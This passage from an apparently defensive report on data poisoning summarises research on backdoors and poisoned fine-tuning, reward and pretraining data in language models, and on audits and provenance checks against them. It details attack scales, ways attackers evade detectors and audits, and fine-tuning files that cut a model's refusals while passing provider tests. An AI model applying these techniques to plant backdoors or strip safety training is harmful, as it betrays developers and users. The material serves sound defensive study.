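These drops look small because the test covers all topics. If a quarter of the test comparisons were on the targeted topic and each model reversed its judgement on exactly those, accuracy would fall to about 58% for both DistilBERT and GPT-2. DistilBERT's accuracy fell to 59.1%, so it may have learned the false preference almost completely. GPT-2's fell only to 63.4%, which suggests a partial reversal.

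The evidence about the final language models is weaker. Entezami and Naseh trained three versions of GPT-2, all with fewer than a billion parameters, and scored their responses with the clean reward model. Scores generally fell, but not in the same way for every model, and nobody read the responses to judge whether they had become more hateful.

RankPoison assumes that the attacker can see the whole dataset, which the platform can do but crowd workers cannot. A provenance record that ends when the annotators finish would be accurate but would miss any change the platform made afterward. The same applies to a modified open-source library. By early 2025, users had downloaded one popular library, TRL, more than 8 million times. The researchers don't suggest that anyone has tampered with it, but with that many downloads, a single altered copy might reach many projects.

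### Tasks bought from a supplier

Developers can buy ready-made reinforcement-learning tasks, but none of these experiments tested purchased tasks. The nearest evidence comes from public collections. *Backdoors in RLVR* took its science questions from a dataset refined from web content and its programming problems from a collection drawn from online coding platforms and competitions. People unknown to the developer wrote much of the original material in both. The researchers added the poison themselves, so their work shows what hostile tasks could do, but not whether these collections contain any.

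Buying training tasks could be riskier than downloading them because one supplier may provide the prompt, the reference answer, the verifier and the environment. If the verifier's code is hostile, it can approve behaviour the supplier has hidden in the tasks, and testing the tasks with that verifier will not reveal it. If the supplier buys work from others, Biba's rule applies to every subcontractor who could have changed the tasks, as well as to the seller.

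The attack does not require many tasks. The April 2026 experiment used 200 poisoned tasks, which would be 2% of an order of 10,000, and one subcontractor could plausibly write that many. Replacing the supplier's verifier and confirming all 200 reference answers would not stop the attack.

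## What checks can turn untrusted contributions into trusted ones

Confirming that a reference answer is right tells the developer nothing about the prompt it came with. Other checks are just as specific, so how far a developer can trust a checked record depends on what the check inspects and what it assumes about the attacker:

| Check | What it inspects | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
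| Counting words by class | The prompt, compared with the label | A recurring word or phrase and a known set of classes | Attacks on open-ended writing |
| Filtering unusual records | The whole record | Poisoned records look different from honest ones | Poison that looks ordinary |
| Further training on clean data | No field; it changes the model | The clean data resembles the poisoned data | A backdoor on the original task |
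| Auditing the finished model | The model's responses | A clean base model and a list that includes the attacked task | Weak attacks and tasks not on the list |
| Ratings by many workers plus a trusted sample | The quality of each record | Enough reliable workers, who agree about quality | Records that are harmful but look good |
| Provenance and access control | The history of each field | Accurate records | Harmful text from an authorised contributor |

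### Counting words before training

Raghuram and colleagues designed a check for clean-label backdoors in classification data. For each word w and each class c that an attacker might be aiming for, they calculate

$$\text{score}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w\mid \text{class } c)}{P(w\mid \text{other classes})}$$

P(w | class c) is the word's share of all words in that class's prompts, excluding very common words such as "and". A word that is equally common in every class scores 0.

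In one test, a neutral word was added to 5% of the positive film reviews. It then appeared 185 times in positive prompts and 11 times in negative ones. Each word's score was the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in positive prompts to its frequency in negative ones. With equal numbers of words in both classes, the added word would have scored 2.82, but the positive prompts apparently contained slightly more words, so it scored 2.71. This was still the highest score, followed by 2.34 for "powerful".

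Words that honest reviewers often use as praise can also score highly, so the second step is to insert each high-scoring word into the negative training reviews and count how many the model then classifies as positive. The planted word changed the classification of 91% of the reviews, "powerful" changed 54%, and "portrait", which had the third-highest score, changed 1%.

The planted word ranked first partly because of how the method treats rare words. A word that never appears in a negative review, such as "powerful", would get an infinite score, so the method raises very low counts to a minimum. The published scores imply that this minimum is about three occurrences. With a minimum of one, "powerful" would have scored about 3.5 and outranked the planted word. The second step would probably still have exposed the backdoor, since Raghuram and colleagues suggest testing about 100 words. However,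 that step works best on strong backdoors. When the researchers poisoned only 3% of the positive reviews, the trigger changed 50% of verdicts, no more than "powerful" did in the first test.

Mislabelled reviews are harder to find this way because the attacker needs few of them. The 17 that were enough in the earlier comparison would bring the word's count to roughly 21 in positive prompts and 11 in negative ones, giving it a score of only about 0.5. In the researchers' test, the trigger ranked 639th, so a developer would have to test hundreds of words to reach it. With twice as many mislabelled reviews, it ranked 149th. An attacker can also lower each trigger word's score by dividing the mislabelled reviews among several synonyms.

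The method counts words in the whole prompt, so the developer doesn't have to trust the instruction. In Xu and colleagues' attack, the replacement instruction appeared only with one answer, so its distinctive words should score highly, although Raghuram and colleagues did not test this. The method needs a known set of classes because it compares the prompts for one answer with the prompts for the others. A collection of poems has no such classes. The developer could sort open-ended responses into categories, such as refusals and answers, but choosing the categories means guessing what the attacker wants.

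### Filtering unusual records

Other filters, such as ONION, don't need classes. ONION removes words from a text to see whether the rest becomes more predictable to a language model, which would suggest that someone inserted them. According to Raghuram and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found ONION ineffective against their own poisoned instructions. It may also fail on any trigger that is a grammatical, innocuous phrase.

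Wan and colleagues tried removing the training examples with the highest loss. In the toy model from earlier, a favourable review with the correct label has a loss of 0.13 and an unfavourable review with the wrong label has 2.13, so the filter should catch dirty-label poisoning. But honest mistakes and difficult reviews also have high losses, and clean-label poison may not. They concluded that filtering data and using smaller models both gave only moderate protection while reducing accuracy.

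Furukawa and Oprea tested several filters on the records they had designed to make a model leak other people's questions. They report each filter's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that are really poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned records that the filter flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The best filter tested, a 2019 method for detecting unusual text, scored 0.378, where a perfect filter scores 1. It missed most of the poisoned records, so its recall was below 50%. Its recall must also have been at least about 23%, because even a filter with perfect precision needs that much to score 0.378. If recall was 38%, precision was also about 38%, and for every 100 poisoned records the filter would catch 38, miss 62 and wrongly flag about 62 clean ones.

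Catching a third or half of the poisoned examples may achieve very little. In the same study, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 leaked slightly more with 50 poisoned examples than with 100. A developer who removed half of 100 poisoned examples could be left with the same leak, and an attacker who expected the filter could submit more.

Some training data can make a model less safe without containing anything a content filter would find. In tests by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs cut the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused from 74% to 6%, and the share that Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused from 100% to 22%. The attacker was a customer of a fine-tuning service who controlled the whole dataset and how training proceeded, so the tests provide little evidence about the effect of ten such pairs in someone else's large dataset.

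### Training settings that weaken an attack

A developer who can't find the poison might still choose training settings that make it less effective. PoisonForge, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues built around tasks such as poem writing, normally applies the loss only to the response. When they also applied it to the instruction, the attack's average success rate on three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%, possibly because the instruction tokens took up a share of each update. But Furukawa and Oprea found that leaving the prompt out of the loss protected other contributors' questions from leaking. The developer may therefore have to choose between limiting poisoning and limiting leaks.

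Full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, also appeared to help. In PoisonForge, the average poisoning success rate was 4.7% with full fine-tuning and 43.1% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. But the LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times higher. In the later *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues fully fine-tuned 72 poisoned models at different learning rates, and in 16 of them the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses. All 16 had used the higher rate, so the lower learning rate may explain much of full fine-tuning's apparent protection in PoisonForge.

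PoisonForge can also help a developer estimate which tasks are most exposed. It trains a classifier to predict whether an attack would have a high, medium or low success rate from features such as the length of the response and how often the planted content appeared in each example. The classifier was right 71% of the time on poem writing but only 38% and 48% on two other writing tasks. Its accuracy on those two rose to 83% and 75% when it also used the length of the task's input and was trained on several tasks, with the tested task left out. A poem that starts from a short title leaves more room for planted content than a story that must include a list of facts. But the classifier needs to know the attacker's design, so it can't detect an attack. Standard benchmarks wouldn't detect one either, because poisoning changed the models' scores on three of them by an average of 1 percentage point.

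Methods that restrict how training changes the weights have had modest results on openly harmful data. Li and colleagues mixed 250 harmful question-and-answer pairs into about 5,000 training examples and tested SaLoRA, which tries to avoid changing the weights that matter most for safety. Using SaLoRA lowered the share of harmful requests that the models complied with from 96% to 84% for one model and from 94% to 88% for the other. A method called Lisa, which alternates between safety training and the developer's task, lowered the share of harmful responses by between 5.5 and 12.5 percentage points, but more than three-quarters of responses remained harmful in the results Li and colleagues list in full.

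### Further training on clean data

If the poison is already in the model, the developer can train it further on data from a source they trust. Raghuram and colleagues took the FLAN-T5-small model with their clean-label backdoor from SST2 film reviews and trained it on clean restaurant or product reviews. These are the attack success rates:

| Test reviews | Never poisoned | Poisoned | After 20,000 Yelp reviews | After 20,000 Amazon reviews | After 100,000 Yelp reviews |
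|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST2) | 9.9% | 99.2% | 86.4% | 72.4% | 52.9% |
| Full-length film reviews (IMDB) | 6.7% | 72.9% | 13.2% | 14.3% | 9.3% |
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 3.0% | 85.0% | 11.1% | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| Products (Amazon) | 3.7% | 77.5% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 7.6% |

The extra training removed most of the backdoor's effect on reviews unlike those the attacker had poisoned, but much of the effect remained on SST2. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the trigger together with other words common in SST2, and that the clean reviews rarely contained those words. Results were similar for a model about ten times larger.

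The paper describes the clean dataset as small, but SST2 has only 6,920 training reviews. Twenty thousand clean reviews are almost three times that number, and 100,000 are over 14 times. A developer with that much trustworthy data might prefer to start again from the base model, assuming it is clean.

The SST2 row also fits Xu and colleagues' finding that poisoned instructions still worked at least 74% of the time after further training on another dataset. They reported that RLHF and clean demonstrations might reduce the problem to some degree. Demonstrations are solved examples that the developer puts in the prompt, so they leave the backdoor in the weights and help only in prompts that include them.

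### Auditing the finished model

Someone who receives a fine-tuned model without its training data can test only the model. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun et al., October 2026) describes an audit for the kind of poisoning that PoisonForge measures, where the task is the trigger. The auditor needs access to both the base and fine-tuned models, and a list of tasks to try.

The first stage identifies the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. Both models read the same prompts for 141 tasks, each followed by the beginning of a response that the base model wrote. At every position in that response, the auditor compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

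$$D=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Suppose the base model gives "kettle" and "teapot" a probability of 50% each, while the fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is then about 0.10, and it would be 0 if the models agreed. The auditor averages the divergence for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

Legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model, so the second stage examines the models' responses. The auditor samples 90 responses from each model on each of the three tasks and looks for words or short phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses but in none of the base model's.

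Sun and colleagues tested the audit on 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. In 53 of them, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses to the target task, which the researchers counted as a successful attack. The audit identified the right task for 45 of those 53 models and for 11 of the other 55. It also flagged one of 30 clean models.

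The good result on successful attacks is partly a matter of definition, because the audit's threshold is the same 60%. An attack that put a brand name into half of a model's poems would count as unsuccessful here, although the developer might see it differently. False alarms also matter more if poisoned models are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 models are poisoned. At the rates in this test, the audit would correctly identify about 5 of those 10 but also flag about 33 clean models, so roughly one flag in seven would be genuine. (The rate for clean models comes from a single false alarm, so it could easily be higher or lower.)

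Without the comparison to the base model's responses, the second stage would have flagged 28 of the 30 clean models. But the comparison can hide an attack, because the audit discards a planted word that the base model already uses for the task. If somebody had poisoned the base model too, the planted content could appear in both models' responses and escape notice.

The audit's biggest limitation is its list of tasks. Without the target task on the list, it classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It also became less accurate with broader training data. It identified the right task for 8 of 12 poisoned models when the data included 20 ordinary tasks, but for at most 2 when it included 40 or 100. Honest training had changed the model's behavior on so many tasks that the poisoned one usually fell outside the top three. Keeping ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to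 8, but generating responses took 3.3 times as much compute. In the main experiment, keeping ten tasks also led to false alarms on three of eight clean models, compared with none when keeping three. The audit would probably have the same difficulty with a model trained on a mix like FLAN's.

An attacker who knows about the audit can also vary how the responses express the planted content. Most of these attempts also weakened the attack, but one kept its success rate above 60% across the wordings, and no single wording reached the threshold.

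Audits that search for triggers don't fill these gaps. The researchers ran an existing trigger-reconstruction method on 18 of their poisoned models, and it flagged none. It detected two of four models that did have an explicit trigger. A clean result from either kind of audit is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of the attacks the other kind is meant to find.

### Many raters and a small trusted sample

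Checking every contribution personally is expensive, so a developer might have contributors rate one another's work and then check a small sample. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, worked out when this can succeed. In their model, n workers rate n items. A share α of the workers are reliable, and the rest may give any ratings they like and may work together. A share β of the items are good. The manager wants to collect almost all the good items while keeping the share of bad ones in the collection below ε. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this takes

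$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^{3}\,\epsilon^{4}}\ \text{ratings per worker} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\beta\,\epsilon^{2}}\ \text{ratings by the manager}$$

Neither quantity depends on n, so a larger dataset doesn't mean more work for the manager. The method can also work when most workers are hostile, which would defeat an ordinary vote, because the manager's own ratings help identify which group of workers to believe.

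These bounds can require many ratings. If half the workers are reliable, half the items are good and the manager will accept 10% bad items, the formulas give 200 ratings by the manager and 160,000 by each worker. For 1% bad items, they give 20,000 and 1.6 billion. These are worst-case guarantees. A practical system might need far fewer ratings, but it would not be guaranteed to work. Even the 1% limit would allow as high a share of bad examples as the attack in PoisonForge needed.

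*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) is about learning directly from a dataset in which only a share α of the records comes from the source of interest and the rest can be anything. Suppose 1,000 people submit scores for a kettle, and 300 of them are honest and give it about 7 out of 10. An attacker adds 350 scores around 2 and 350 around 9. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone which group is honest, but an algorithm can return a short list of answers, here 2, 7 and 9, with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. A few trusted scores are then enough to choose among them. The paper proves results of this kind for a broad class of learning problems.

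These guarantees don't carry over directly to language models, partly because the general result covers convex losses and the loss of a large neural network is not convex. A convex loss has no separate valleys where training can get stuck.

A more basic problem is that the guarantee covers average performance on honest data, where a backdoored model can also perform well. If a trigger appears in a fraction q of ordinary prompts, a model that fails every time it sees the trigger has an average error at most q higher than a clean model's. When q is one in a million, that difference is too small to affect the guarantee. The small trusted sample is also unlikely to contain the trigger, so it can't help the developer choose between the two models.

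The ratings have a similar weakness. The 2016 result assumes that reliable workers broadly agree with the manager about what is good, which is reasonable for spelling but less so for harmlessness. Clean-label poison can also correctly receive good ratings from both the manager and the workers, because its labels are correct.

### Provenance records and access control

The developer can use a provenance record to see which account submitted a field, when it arrived and who has edited it since. If the shop stores a digital fingerprint of every record when it arrives, a record whose review or label is later changed will no longer match its fingerprint. That could expose someone who tampers with stored data. Fingerprints would not stop a hostile training platform like the one Entezami and Naseh described, which can swap the labels after loading the correct records.

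Access control limits who can write to a field. If only two employees can change the instruction, the developer has to trust far fewer people than with an open template library. Access control also keeps the people who write prompts separate from the people who judge the answers, as long as the accounts belong to different people.

Neither a signed and dated record nor permission to write shows that a text is harmless. A poisoned review can be signed and dated, and an account with write permission may belong to the attacker. The record may also name the wrong author, since a contractor may have pasted in a chatbot's answer.

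Provenance makes other checks more useful, though. If a developer discovers that one account submitted poisoned examples, they can use the record to find which other examples to remove, which dataset versions contained them and which models need retraining. Provenance could also supply the classes that the word-frequency score needs, because a developer could compare the words in one contributor's prompts with everybody else's. None of the studies described here tested that, and an attacker with many accounts could spread the phrase among them. Sun and colleagues point out that auditing a finished model depends on having kept the base version and knowing which one it was.

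### The same defences against other attacks

Most papers test a defence on the attack it was designed for. In their May 2026 survey, Li and colleagues divided attacks and defences into those that act before, during and after fine-tuning, then tested several defences on attacks from a different phase. They concluded that defences for one phase rarely work on attacks from another.

Several of the tests used the survey's long-trigger attack on safety training. The researchers tried three remedies. Realignment trains the model on 50 more examples of refusing harmful requests. Antidote removes the weights that seem most involved in harmful responses. Safe LoRA adjusts the weights that LoRA added, to bring them closer to the direction in which safety training had moved the model. The figures are attack success rates before and after each remedy:

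| Model | Realignment | Antidote | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 84% → 86% | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3B | 96% → 100% | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 82% → 88% | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen-4B | 64% → 72% | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 56% → 6% | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |

Antidote substantially reduced the attack's success on only one model. After Antidote was applied, Llama-3B accepted 88% of harmful requests even without the trigger, up from 4%. Realignment raised that share from 10% to 100% on the same model. Safe LoRA was more consistent and did not cause this harm, but most of its improvements were small.

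Before any remedy was applied, the same attack on Qwen-4B-Instruct succeeded 56% of the time in one experiment, 4% in another and 8% in a third, so the attack was unreliable on that model. Each test used only 50 prompts, so a single response changes the success rate by 2 percentage points. The table is good evidence that none of these remedies works everywhere, but the smaller differences between them could easily be due to chance.

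Safe LoRA did worse against a backdoor in a downloaded LoRA file that the victim merges into the model without further training. It lowered the attack's success rate by at most 4 percentage points, leaving it between 87% and 93%. Li and colleagues suggest that this backdoor sits in parts of the network that safety training barely affects, so Safe LoRA has little to correct.

They also tested BEAT, which tries to detect triggers in prompts while a model is in use. Its creators reported a score of 99.6% on a measure of how well it ranks triggered prompts above clean ones, where 50% is no better than chance. Against the long triggers, BEAT gave a useful signal on only one of five models, and on that model it caught only 2% of triggered prompts when allowed false alarms on 5% of clean ones. Its ranking scores on Llama-3B and Qwen-4B were 4% and 10%, which means it separated the prompts quite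 well but usually ranked the clean ones higher. A developer could reverse the ranking, but would need a model with a known backdoor to discover that this was necessary.

The phase may not be the main reason for these failures. The survey's models had between 1 and 4 billion parameters, while BEAT's near-perfect result came from models with 7 to 8 billion. Some defences also failed within their own phase. For example, the survey places both Safe LoRA and the attack on a model's word representations after fine-tuning, but Safe LoRA completely removed that backdoor in only one of six tests. BEEAR, a repair method for finished models, did carry over. It cut the success of the long-trigger attack from 52% to 0% on Qwen-4B and from 21% to 1% on Qwen-4B-Instruct, but barely helped on Llama-1B. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the phase, so a developer who wants to rely on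 one of these defences would have to plant a known backdoor in a copy of their own model and check whether the defence removes it.

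## How to draw a threat model from who can write each part

A developer who plants a known backdoor as a test has to decide which attacker to imitate. A threat model makes that choice less arbitrary by stating what the developer is protecting, who might attack it, and what the attacker can write, see and know. The developer can build one from the training data by listing the fields at each stage, who can affect each field, and where it goes next, then applying the integrity rule and describing the attacker.

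### From fields to levels of trust

Take the shop's reply-writing model. Staff wrote one instruction, customers write complaints, and the shop's current model writes two replies to each complaint. Contractors pick the better reply. The shop trains a reward model on their choices, then runs reinforcement learning on the same complaints. The first three steps produce this worksheet:

| Field | Who writes it | Who else can steer it | Who checks it | Where it goes next |
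|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Two employees | Nobody | A third employee reviews every change | Every stage |
| Complaint | A customer | Nobody | Software removes personal details | Reinforcement learning |
| Two replies | The shop's model | The customer, through the complaint | Nobody | The preferred one may become a supervised example |
| Preference label | A contractor | The customer, through the complaint and the replies | Staff re-rank a sample | The reward model |

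The third column is the easiest to get wrong. It should list anyone whose text the writer reads and anyone who decides which records to keep. If an employee's script drops complaints under 20 words, the employee has influenced the dataset without writing any of it.

An entry in the fourth column counts only if the check could detect the attack in question. Software that removes names and addresses from a complaint doesn't detect a trigger phrase, so the complaint counts as unchecked for that attack.

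The last column matters because a field can be harmless at one stage and dangerous at the next. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, reusing the prompts carried the backdoor from the reward model into the language model. A field that feeds two stages needs a separate row for each stage.

Under the integrity rule, with staff at 3, contractors at 2 and the public at 1 as before, the instruction stays at 3 and everything else falls to 1, including the preference label, because the contractor read a customer's complaint before choosing. These levels are correct but not very informative, so the developer should also record whose influence lowered each one and how. A contractor can corrupt a label with one click, while a customer has to write a complaint that leads an honest contractor to prefer the wrong reply, which is much harder. Having staff re-rank the pair addresses both risks, but it does not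 make the complaint more trustworthy.

Other pipelines have other contributors. For the five most common kinds, the worksheet usually comes out like this:

| Contributor | Writes | Can steer | Needs from others | A useful restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt writer | The instruction, the input text or both | Any response that someone writes afterwards | Answers or rankings that happen to suit the attack | Choose who answers or ranks each prompt at random |
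| Answer writer | The response | Later stages that reuse the response | Prompts with wording that can serve as a trigger | Have a second person answer some of the same prompts |
| Ranker | The preference label | What the reward model scores highly | A trigger in other people's prompts, for a backdoor | Don't let rankers choose their own pairs |
| User who votes | The prompt and the vote | The model's response | A developer who trains on the conversation | Limit votes per subject as well as per account |
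| Task vendor | The task and reference answer, sometimes the verifier and environment | Which of the model's actions earn a reward | Nothing, if it supplies all four parts | Write the verifier in-house |

One person can appear in several rows of the worksheet, as Anthropic's crowd workers did, so the developer should fill it in by person as well as by field.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

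The attacker's goal determines which honest data will counteract the attack. For example, contractors' politeness ratings will hardly hinder an attacker who wants the model's replies to mention a rival's kettle.

Knowledge means what the attacker can see of the dataset, the base model and the training settings. A hostile training platform or an employee with access to storage can read every comparison, but a contractor sees only his own queue.

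The budget is the number of records the attacker can supply, which is often easier to think about as a number of people. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons from 500 annotators, each of whom writes 200 prompts and ranks the responses to them. Rando and Tramèr's attack corrupted the reward model at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and reached the language model at 5%. In this dataset, 0.5% is 500 records, which would take three colluding annotators, since two could supply only 400. At 5%, the attacker would need 5,000 records, or 25 annotators.

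An attacker may mix honest work with poisoned work to avoid notice. If the attack needs R records, each account may submit k, and the conspirators poison a share u of what they submit, the number of accounts is

$$A=\left\lceil \frac{R}{k\,u}\right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. If the conspirators poisoned only half of their records, the two attacks would take five and 50 accounts instead of three and 25. If the developer lowered the cap k from 200 records to 50, the original three and 25 accounts would rise to 10 and 100, but the developer would have to recruit and train 2,000 annotators to get the same amount of data.

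The formula gives a number of accounts, and one person can open several. On a site that barely checks identities, an attacker might open 25 accounts in an afternoon and avoid the difficulty and risk of recruiting 25 strangers. The example also holds only if everyone does the same amount of work. If the developer sets no cap, a single annotator who ranks 5,000 pairs reaches 5% alone.

With these details, the shop can write a threat model that is specific enough to test: "A contractor with three accounts, who can rank 600 pairs and can't see anyone else's, wants the chatbot to recommend a rival's product whenever a complaint mentions a certain brand." Staff can relabel 600 suitable pairs in a copy of the data, train on it, and check whether the chatbot recommends the rival's product.

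They should still run that test, even if 600 of 100,000 records is only 0.6% and some paper reported that an attack failed below 5%. A published result shows only whether one attack worked on one model at a certain rate. It does not establish a safe rate for a different model, and even on the same model a more skilful attacker might have needed fewer records.

### Share or absolute number

The figure of 25 annotators assumes that the attack needs a fixed share of the data. Rando and Tramèr's 5% was about 2,125 comparisons. If an attack needs that many regardless of the dataset's size, 11 of the 500 annotators could carry it out. The difference grows with the dataset. With a million comparisons from 5,000 annotators, the attacker would need 250 people to supply 5% of the data, but still only 11 to supply 2,125 comparisons.

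The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from pretraining, the first round of training on general text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

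Souly and colleagues then tested supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had a total of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

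For the Llama experiments, they fitted a formula for the attack success rate S with m poisoned examples in a set of n:

$$S(m,n)=0.86\; n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

As m grows, 0.86^m shrinks towards zero, so the power of n approaches 1 and S approaches 86%. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The attacker therefore needs about four more examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their results equally well, so this one should not be used far outside the range they tested.

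*The 'Sure' Trap* reports similar numbers. With training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, models agreed to nearly all triggered requests once 20 to 50 of the examples were poisoned.

We would expect this from the earlier toy model, because the extra clean data in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests consisted of ordinary instructions without the trigger. Examples that contain the trigger but show the correct behaviour should weaken a backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test them. A developer rarely gets such examples by accident unless the trigger is a common phrase.

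"Near-constant" means that the number of poisoned examples needed barely changes as the dataset grows. The number still varies a great deal with the behaviour and the training settings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed far more poisoned examples for a harder task, which was to train Qwen3-4B, a model that can operate software, to add a hidden malicious command to its work when a trigger was present. In 161 training runs with different amounts of poisoned and clean data, the attack never reached their 90% standard for success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the set. Success became common from about 1,000. Chance had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended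 with almost the same training loss but success rates between 23% and 99.7%, so one failed attempt to plant a test backdoor offers little reassurance.

In that study, the share of poisoned examples affected whether a backdoor stayed hidden, which Pallakonda and colleagues defined as acting on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The clean data helped the attacker by training the model to respond normally when the trigger was absent.

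More complex behaviour may be harder still to plant during pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that produced gibberish, led to a success rate of at most 1.4% in a 4-billion-parameter model after all its later training, even with 32 attempts at each task. Using 50,000 documents did no better. The researchers ran each test only once, but the results are a good reason not to assume that 250 documents are always enough.

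Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even make a fixed set of poisoned examples more effective. In one experiment, 600 training examples paired a particular user name with outdated bird names. Earlier work had shown that training on such names can make a model write as if it lived in the 19th century. Trained on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B wrote this way in 8.1% of its responses to that user. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received current bird names raised the share to 71.9%, while responses to other users rarely changed. In another experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no measurable effect but succeeded 72% of the time when 100,000 clean ones were added.

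Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the model link the odd behaviour to the trigger. The task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned examples, so the model cannot tell from those alone which one goes with the behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out the task. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, but the attacker still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. With another model, reducing the poisoned bird examples from 600 to 100 in a training set of the same size lowered the rate from 77.3% to 7.7%.

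A developer should therefore test a batch from a new supplier by training on a realistic mixture of that batch and other data. A small model trained on the batch alone could show nothing wrong, even though the same batch might produce a backdoor once it joins the rest of the data.

These experiments also cast doubt on the common advice to add clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. OWASP lists this as a control against poisoning only when the poisoned examples are few, but in these experiments a few were enough to poison the model, and the clean data barely reduced their effect.

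The order of training may be more useful than the amount of data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to almost zero. A developer could therefore train on the least trusted sources first, without using extra compute. Relying on this alone would be unwise, because Raghuram and colleagues' backdoor still worked on about half of the film reviews after the model was trained on 100,000 clean restaurant reviews.

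None of these experiments used preference labels. The number may also matter for a reward model if the flipped labels are its only evidence about triggered prompts. Reinforcement learning could be different, because if the developer draws a fixed 30,000 prompts from a growing pool, the draw includes fewer triggered prompts as their share of the pool falls. PoisonBench, which did test preference learning, found that the effect declined slowly as the poisoning rate fell. Until someone separates the effect of the number from that of the share in a full RLHF pipeline, a cautious developer would calculate the head count both ways and plan for the smaller one.

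### Customers who upload a whole fine-tuning set

Some companies let customers fine-tune a commercial model by uploading a file of examples. The customer then controls every field, so a worksheet listing who can write each field would name the customer in every row. In this case, the company wants to protect the safety training it has already given the model, and the attacker is the customer.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested this with files of 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2%) were harmful. They uploaded the files to OpenAI's fine-tuning service for four GPT models released between 2023 and 2024. When the harmful examples showed compliance with harmful requests, all four models learned at least a moderate amount of harmful behaviour. OpenAI's tests caught the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the company disabled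 them. But when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a modified file, it passed those tests, and its refusal rate on harmful test requests fell from 94% to 4%.

Checking the finished model therefore caught something that checking the file had missed, though it did not catch everything. The company can run such checks well because it has the original model for comparison. It can't rely on filtering the file's content, since even ten harmless question-and-answer pairs weakened refusals in Li and colleagues' tests. These results come from older models, and OpenAI may have changed its checks since.

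Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned 24 open models, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, on the same kinds of file. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour, and the trend was statistically significant for two of the three kinds of poisoned data. Google's Gemma 2 series seemed to show the opposite, and earlier studies with fewer models had given mixed results on size. The general trend is another reason not to assume that a poisoning rate that looks safe for a small model is safe for a large one. Every file had 5,000 examples, so the study can't separate the effect of the share of poisoned examples from the effect of their number.

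Many fine-tuning customers are not attackers, but attackers may have written some of the text they upload. If a shop uploads 5,000 reviews from its shoppers, the AI company sees one contributor, while the shop knows that thousands of strangers wrote the text. The company will probably look for harmful content, but it would have no reason to object to a neutral phrase that appears only in favourable reviews. The shop has to draw its own threat model before uploading the file, because nobody else knows who wrote what.

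### How existing frameworks divide the problem

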